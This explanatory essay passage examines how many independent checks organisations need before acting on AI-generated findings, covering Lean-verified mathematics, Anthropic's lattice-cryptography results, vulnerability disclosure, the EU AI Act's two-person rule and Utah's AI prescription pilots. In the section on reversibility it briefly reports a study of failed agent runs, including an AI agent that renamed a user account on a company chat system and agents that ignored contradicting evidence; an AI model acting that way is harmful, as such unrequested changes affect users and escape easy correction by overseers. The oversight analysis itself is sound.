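Results with Lean proofs also needed people to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems, and nobody had done this when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. The amount of work involved varies greatly. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, so there is little room for error. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the Lean check. A theorem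 that depends on dozens of new definitions would need much more reading, even if its proof were shorter.

A survey of results by another researcher should not count as a confirmation if it does not verify the results. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 groups of results from the release for reusable ideas. Xie corrected some statements, hypotheses and counts, but did not run any of the Lean proofs or certify the arguments.

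### One sign error in three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. These numbers cover only the problems people had found in four days, so they aren't an error rate for the whole release.

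The error spread because the dependent papers took the construction as given. A reviewer of either one could have found its own reasoning sound and confirmed a result that had no valid proof. Three reviewers could have done the same. They would have needed to check the first paper, where a single correction would have exposed the problem in all three. (The theorems may still be true, since a broken proof doesn't make its conclusion false.)

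Another paper in the release shows how relying on other new results lowers confidence in a proof. It concludes, for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Even if experts confirmed the 62 pages beyond doubt, that chance would rise only to about 90%.

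Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, so its Lean proof also removes one source of doubt about each. Experts with little time should therefore start with papers that many others rely on.

### The lattice attack

In cryptography, a check also has to establish whether a correct result threatens anything people use. Some attacks show this directly. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys for two challenge keys in HAWK-256, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). HAWK is a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard but had not adopted. Anyone can check a recovered key by signing a message with it and verifying the signature with the public key.

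The results Anthropic published in November were harder to assess because no existing computer can run the attack they describe. They concern ML-KEM, a US standard for setting up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. NIST chose both because they are meant to resist future quantum computers. Their security relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

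One such problem is to recover secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) gives an example with two secrets, a and b. Solving 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14 gives a = 2 and b = 3. If hidden errors change the totals to 14 and 13, the same method wrongly gives a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. With hundreds of secrets, nobody knows a fast way to find the right answer.

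An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster in theory, and Lean checked the proofs. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. By the last weekend of the month, rumours were circulating that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, announced that it had formed to review such discoveries.

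On 30 November, Anthropic published the papers and the panel published its assessment. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. It gives the running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as

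n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a quantity that grows with k.

An invented example shows how an attack that is faster in theory can be useless in practice. Suppose poly(k) is 16 and the logarithm is to base 2. When n is 256, the new attack takes 256^(16 × 8) operations, or 2^1024. An older attack that takes 2^n operations needs only 2^256. The new attack becomes faster once n reaches about 2,000, and its advantage grows from there. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256. Their stronger versions have more components, which raises k and makes the new attack even slower.

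The panel also estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the two standards.

The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. If those models tend to miss the same things as Claude, the estimate is less independent than it looks. An arithmetic error is unlikely to matter, because even if the true figure were 2^100 times lower than 2^1000, it would still be 2^900. The greater danger is that the cryptographers and the models missed a much better version of the attack. The panel thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

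The number of cryptographers on the panel is also a poor guide to how many checks took place. Only "several" of them received the results on 16 November, and the joint statement doesn't record who examined which part. The same problem arises in k-of-n approval, where the number of approvers doesn't show how much separate evidence they had.

Lean also couldn't check Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack on these systems using ordinary computers. A failed search is evidence of security only if the search was thorough. The panel therefore asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) finds the published result mildly reassuring because it suggests that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found no better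 attack.

### Correctness, cost and advice to users

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. By then, different checks had answered four questions.

| Question | Who or what answered it | Answer | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proofs establish the formal theorems? | Lean | Yes | Whether the theorems match every claim in the papers |
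| Is the attack practical? | Cryptography Incident Review Group | No, by an enormous margin | How far others can improve it |
| Are the standards still sound? | NIST | Yes | What evidence NIST relied on |
| What should users do? | Cryptography Incident Review Group and NIST | Continue the move to post-quantum encryption, and speed it up according to NIST | How quickly each organisation can move safely |

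The uncertainty in the first row matters in practice. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo points out that formal correctness does not establish that a theorem is equivalent to every published claim, and he links to a page on "departures" in Anthropic's repository.

NIST's statement is hard to assess as evidence because it gives no technical details. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement also doesn't seem to address separate AI discoveries that companies disclosed privately to the US government. Valsorda infers from official advice that those discoveries may weaken 256-bit elliptic curves, an older and widely used form of encryption. Outsiders could not check this because neither the companies nor the government had published the findings. The lattice results and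 the private discoveries therefore need separate assessments, even though both were in the news the same week.

On 1 December, before NIST had commented, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) told organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys could introduce a mistake that exposed their data. It said those still planning a move should watch for guidance. The panel recommended continuing the move, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and considering combinations of systems based on different mathematics.

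These recommendations are mostly compatible. The new attack gives the pharmacy no reason to switch if its site already uses ML-KEM. But if the site still relies only on older encryption, waiting would leave it with a system that a future quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Neither recommendation follows from the Lean proof, though both assume that someone has understood the proof's result about n and k.

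### Whether people still need to read the proofs

Machine checking makes human proof-reading largely unnecessary for the individual steps of a formal proof. Human referees are slow, get tired, and can all accept the same plausible mistake. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, another person reading it line by line is unlikely to find an error in the logic. The kernel could contain a bug, but a second checker written by a different team would be a better safeguard against that than a third mathematician reading 199 pages.

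DeMillo disagrees with this confidence in machines. He co-wrote a 1979 paper arguing that theorems become reliable through a social process in which mathematicians discuss, use and criticise them. His blog now collects cases of flawed kernels and misleading formal statements. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics more broadly accuses OpenAI of disregarding the research norms that keep mathematics trustworthy.

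This second view is most persuasive about what happens after Lean accepts a proof. When the lattice paper appeared, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), singled out the fact that the computation the attack requires grows exponentially with the number of components. The threat to encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth. A proof checker would accept the theorem whether or not anyone had noticed this. To judge whether the growth can be reduced, researchers have to understand why the attack works.

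Several experts are useful here because the questions call for different knowledge. A specialist in lattices can look for a better attack, a specialist in quantum computing can estimate the computing resources needed to run it, and an engineer can say what would go wrong if millions of websites changed their encryption quickly. Even if three lattice specialists agreed about the mathematics, they might give poor advice about changing the websites' encryption.

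People also need to check the formal statement. A second reader can help here too, especially one who has not seen the model's explanation.

The case for traditional refereeing is much stronger for the October results that have no Lean proof. Even for those results, formalising the argument may be a better next step than finding another referee, especially if other papers depend on it. Someone trying to write every step for Lean would probably have found the sign error before two more papers relied on it.

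## Choosing the number and kind of checks for a decision

The pharmacy's three-signature rule sets the number of checks before anyone knows how a finding could be wrong or what the team might do about it. An organisation can instead work out the number for each decision, in seven steps:

1. State the finding so that it can fail.
2. Estimate the losses and calculate the action threshold.
3. List the ways the finding could be wrong.
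4. Match each check to the failures it can detect.
5. Count separate routes to the evidence, not signatures.
6. Fix a stopping rule.
7. Choose a reversible first step while checking continues.

In an emergency, the team should take the reversible step first and work through the rest afterwards.

### From a report to a plan

A finding is easier to test when it names the system, the attacker's way in and the effect, because an engineer then knows what to try and what result would count against it. An example is "Anyone who sends a specially built image through the pharmacy's photo form can run commands on its server." A claim like "The image program has a serious flaw" is hard to refute because almost any bug would fit it.

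The team needs a separate threshold for each response it might make. The threshold, expressed as odds, is L/B, the loss divided by the gain. In the 70/90/20 example, one confirmation raises the odds from 2.3 to 10.5, and a second raises them to 47. If a response does five times as much harm when the finding is false as it does good when the finding is true, one confirmation is enough. If it does 20 times as much harm, the team needs two. This calculation requires each later reviewer's error rates to be the rates for findings that earlier reviewers have already confirmed.

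A table can then match possible mistakes to checks. For the image flaw, it might look like this:

| How the finding could be wrong | Would reading the code reveal it? | Would a trial attack on a copy of the site? | Would asking whoever built the site's copy of the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report misquotes the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| A check elsewhere in the code makes the flaw harmless | Perhaps | Yes | No |
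| The pharmacy's build leaves out the faulty part | No | Yes | Yes |
| The test copy lacks a protection that the live site has | No | No | Perhaps |

Having a second engineer read the code would add a column with the same answers as the first. The bottom row has no "yes", so the team should also have someone compare the test copy's settings with the live site's.

The model's own log may already contain evidence against the finding. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of the runs, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. These percentages are approximate because an AI model did the annotation, but searching the log takes little effort.

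Two checks are independent if no single false document, faulty tool or mistaken belief could make both confirm a false finding. Few checks are completely independent, so the form should record what each reviewer relied on.

The stopping rule should include a deadline and a default outcome in case the team is still undecided by then. Otherwise, indecision has the same effect as deciding to do nothing. The team should write the rule before the first verdict, so that nobody adjusts it to suit the result.

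### What moves the number

The number of checks a finding needs rises with the harm from acting on it if it is false and falls with the harm from ignoring it if it is true, so a serious finding doesn't always need more checks. The pharmacy's rule considers only how bad the flaw would be if it were real, and a worse flaw is a reason to act sooner.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much to automate a security task. He would let software install a patch on a small group of machines without individual approval if the patch had passed automatic tests and the software could restore the old version. But he would want a person to approve cutting off a live server if software could not restore it automatically.

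A team should test its method of undoing a mistake before relying on it, because undoing one can be hard. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that renamed a user account on a company's chat system. Resetting the agent would not have changed the name back.

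When time is short, people may have to decide what to do before the finding arrives. For attacks that could succeed before a competent person could finish a check, Ghanem suggests that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions the software may take. The pharmacy could let its monitoring software switch off photo uploads for up to 12 hours, at most twice a week, and have an engineer review each case the next morning.

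A machine check can replace human checks of the property it tests, if it doesn't share the model's errors. A sanitizer can show that a program misused memory, but it can't show whether a pharmacist should be able to see another branch's records.

The usual error rates don't apply when an attacker may have designed a false finding to fool reviewers. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of true findings, 20% of ordinary false ones, and 80% of false ones designed by an attacker. A confirmation normally multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), but against the attacker's findings it multiplies them by only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8). Even three confirmations would multiply the odds by only 1.4, much less than one ordinary confirmation does. The team therefore needs a way to reach the evidence that is outside the attacker's control.

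### A reversible configuration change

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the image flaw is real and affects the pharmacy's site. As before, a night offline costs $20,000, a break-in costs $200,000, and a real flaw brings a 20% chance of a break-in tonight. If the flaw is real, the expected loss from doing nothing is therefore $40,000. Switching off photo uploads would remove the danger and cost $500 in staff time, because patients would have to type in their details.

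Here L is $500 and B is $39,500, so the action threshold for switching off uploads is 1.25%. The team should switch them off without waiting for anyone to confirm the finding. Closing the whole site has a threshold of 50%, so the same evidence does not justify it. Once uploads are off, closing the site would add no protection against this flaw.

An engineer should still check that the change works and that patients can order without a photo. This is a check on the action, and it takes minutes.

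Turning uploads back on before there is a patch requires more evidence. If the costs are the same every night, the probability that the flaw is real and affects the site must fall below 1.25%. One rejection by a reviewer like those in the 70/90/20 example lowers that probability from 30% to about 5%, and a second, independent rejection lowers it to about 0.7%. The team can therefore switch uploads off without any checks but needs two independent rejections to switch them back on.

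### Public disclosure of a vulnerability

Nobody can retract the details of a vulnerability once they are published. Suppose a security company's model finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 businesses use, and the maintainers need 30 days to write a patch. If the company publishes the details and a workaround today, 4,000 businesses apply the workaround in time and attackers can use the details against the other 6,000. If it waits for the patch, attackers discover the flaw on their own with probability q and can then use it against all 10,000.

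Publishing today leaves fewer businesses exposed on average only if q is above 60%. If q is 10%, waiting leaves an average of 1,000 exposed, compared with 6,000 for publishing today. If attackers are already using the flaw, q is 100% and the company should publish.

These figures assume the flaw is real. If it isn't, early publication makes 4,000 businesses apply a needless workaround but helps no attacker. Confirming the flaw therefore doesn't make early publication safer, and when q is low, confirmation strengthens the case for keeping the details private.

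The company should have an engineer who hasn't read the model's argument reproduce the flaw, and should ask the maintainers privately how it affects users. It should then ask a firm that monitors networks to search its records for attacks. Evidence of an attack would settle the timing and confirm the flaw independently of the model. After these three checks, two people should authorise publication, because it can't be undone.

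A short warning that gives the workaround and leaves out the technical details may be a useful intermediate step. It still carries some risk because it shows attackers where to look.

### Withdrawal of a cryptographic standard

Suppose an AI model finds a faster attack on an encryption standard, and a standards body has to decide whether to withdraw the standard. Withdrawal makes sense only if all four claims in the table are true. The percentages are invented, and each applies only if the claims above it are true.

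| Claim | Probability | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem behind the attack is correct | 99% | A proof checker |
| The theorem means what the announcement says | 95% | A mathematician who writes the formal statement afresh |
| The attack is practical against the key sizes people use | 30% | Two teams that build it separately and test it on small keys |
| Moving to the replacement is safer than staying | 80% | Engineers, and specialists in the replacement |

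Multiplying the four gives a 23% chance that withdrawal is justified. If a needless withdrawal would do nine times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the threshold for withdrawing is 90%.

Removing all doubt about the theorem would raise the 23% by less than one percentage point. Establishing that the attack is practical would raise it to 75%, and also establishing that the replacement is safer would raise it to 94%. The standards body therefore needs strong answers to both questions, and having another mathematician read the proof would not provide either.

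While it waits, the body can ask organisations to list where they use the standard. It can also recommend combining the standard with a second system, so that an attacker has to break both. Delay is more dangerous for encryption than for digital signatures, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once the attack becomes practical. The threshold for withdrawing an encryption standard should therefore be lower, other things being equal.

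The standards body also has to consider deception, because a government that could secretly break the replacement would benefit from a false alarm. The specialists who assess the finding should therefore not all come from one country or employer.

### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

Some laws set the number of checks. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database. According to the official text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, an organisation may act on an identification only if it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

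The rule doesn't apply when a system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. Recital 15 (reproduced by AI Act Explorer) classes this as verification rather than identification.

The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

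As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the year's amendments did not change the Act's general application date, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 14 is one of these, and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, it applies to biometric identification systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

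An inspector can easily verify that an organisation has met a fixed minimum, and the organisation can't argue that it needs no checks at all. But the Act sets the same minimum for a brief delay at a door as for a lasting ban, and two people who separately compare the same pair of photographs are relying on the same evidence.

Suppose a stadium may lawfully compare 50,000 visitors with photographs of banned fans. The system correctly identifies four banned fans and wrongly flags five other visitors. If two guards each confirm 90% of correct matches and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent, 94% of the matches that both confirm will be correct. If the same lookalikes fool both guards, the figure falls to 76%. Such shared errors are a real danger because the system flags people who resemble someone on the list. Asking the visitor for an identity card would help more than adding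 a third guard.

The exception is hard to justify by consequences alone, because a wrong arrest or deportation can do far more harm than wrongly refusing someone entry to a stadium. High volume and urgency are better arguments for it. Even then, an officer can often take a reversible first step, such as holding someone briefly while a colleague checks a second source.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

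Utah reduces the number of checks as an AI system builds up a record. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages. The table compares them with an earlier Utah pilot in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Details of the Legion pilot come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

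| | Nolla Health | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently | First 250 requests, by a clinician |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later review | 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | Random sample each month |
| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | 95% | More than 98% |

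ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the Nolla pilot as having one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The company's more detailed account adds that Nolla can move to the next stage only if there have been no serious adverse events and the state approves in writing.

Requiring more than 98% agreement over 250 prescriptions is a much stricter test than requiring at least 95% over 100. If physicians would disagree with an AI system on 5% of prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 62% chance of meeting the 95% target but less than a 1% chance of meeting the 98% target. The stricter test suits psychiatric drugs, because mistakes with them can do more harm than mistakes with acne cream.

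Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is weak evidence of safety after only 100 patients. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate as high as 3%, which would be alarming for an acne treatment. If there are still no events after 500 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right, because they see its prescription before judging it. The pilot would produce better evidence if physicians sometimes wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

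A percentage also gives every disagreement the same weight. In a third Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, state officials said that reviewers assess each disagreement for risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*. Risk is a better basis for relaxing review, since a disagreement about a dangerous drug interaction matters more than one about the size of a refill.

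In the third stage, Nolla's reviewers could miss a new problem for some time. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a fault affects ten of them. A 10% random sample has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten. Reviewing every side effect will catch some faults that harm patients, but not a treatment that doesn't work.

The company can't relax the protocol on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to it. The agreement lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

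### Delay, scarce reviewers and machine checks

Requiring more checks delays action, and delay also does harm. A reversible first step, such as the pharmacy switching off uploads, often prevents most of that harm. Where no such step exists, the calculation should include the harm from waiting, and the deadline in the stopping rule keeps the review from going on indefinitely.

When there are many actions to review, Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis. Whether he is right depends on how the team chooses the sample.

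Suppose a team has 50 hours a week to check 1,000 findings, of which 50 are false. If it spends three minutes on each and catches 20% of the false ones, it catches ten. If it spends half an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen findings and catches 80% of the false ones among them, it catches only four. But if it can pick 100 risky findings that include 30 of the false ones, it catches 24 at the same 80% rate. The team should still choose a few at random, to find out what risks it has overlooked.

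The strongest objection is that varied machine checks may be more useful than more people. Ghanem accepts that checks need to be independent and that a check can be independent without being done by a person. Suppose a second engineer confirms 90% of the true findings that the first engineer confirmed, but also 40% of the false ones. A testing tool confirms 70% of the true findings and 10% of the false ones. The engineer's confirmation multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 2.25 and the tool's by 7, so the tool is the better choice if accepting a false finding would be very harmful. If missing a true finding would be worse, the engineer may be the better choice, because the tool rejects three times as many true findings.

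Models from different companies can share errors too. In one study Ghanem cites, nine language models made broadly the same coding errors. The team should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap before relying on a second model.

People still have to decide what a system ought to do, because a machine check can only compare the system with a stated requirement. Ghanem also wants a named person to answer for the outcome and someone outside the system to have the power to stop it. People can do all this without approving every finding, so machine checks can take over much of the routine work.

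### Adjusting the number over time

An organisation's first estimate of how many checks it needs will rest partly on guesses. It can replace some of those guesses with measurements by planting errors for checkers to find.

In the 70/90/20 example, two confirmations leave 567 true findings out of 700. For a confirmed finding to meet a threshold of 99% probability of being true, no more than about 1.9% of the false findings can get past both reviewers. The team can test this by planting 300 false findings and having two reviewers judge each one separately. If three get past both, two checks are enough. If 12 do, the probability is only 97.9%, and the team should keep the third check, preferably by a different method. The set should also include findings known to be true, since reviewers who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

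Three out of 300 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. A team that stops doing the third check on every finding should therefore still do it on a random tenth of them, much as Utah's pilot programs keep a sample under review.

Few teams can plant 300 errors quickly, since it takes 6,000 findings if one in 20 is planted. A smaller team can learn something from how often its reviewers reject findings that weren't planted. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. If 5% of findings are false and a reviewer catches 80% of those, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is about one in 3,500.

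Later outcomes can show when a team is using too few checks. Suppose the team expects 1% of the findings it acts on to be false. If that rate is right, four or more false findings in 100 would occur only about 2% of the time, so the team should look for the cause if it sees that many. Adding a reviewer may help if the mistakes were individual slips, but if they all came from the same misleading test copy, the team should replace the copy.

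A team can also require too many checks. If it follows up on rejected findings and learns that many were true, it should consider dropping a check or accepting a majority instead of requiring unanimity.

A team should measure shared errors again after any change to the model or its checker, when it starts using the model on a new kind of code, or when attackers begin sending it false reports. These changes make the old record unreliable, because a count of patients or findings is useful only while it describes the system in use. If Nolla replaced its model after 450 patients, most of the evidence from those patients would be about the old model.

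After a new version arrives, it is safest to return to the original number of checks until the team has enough new evidence. At 100 findings a month, the team needs three months without an error to show that the error rate is below about 1%, and another version may arrive before then. The team can get an early estimate by running the new version on old cases whose outcomes it knows, as long as those outcomes weren't in the model's training data.
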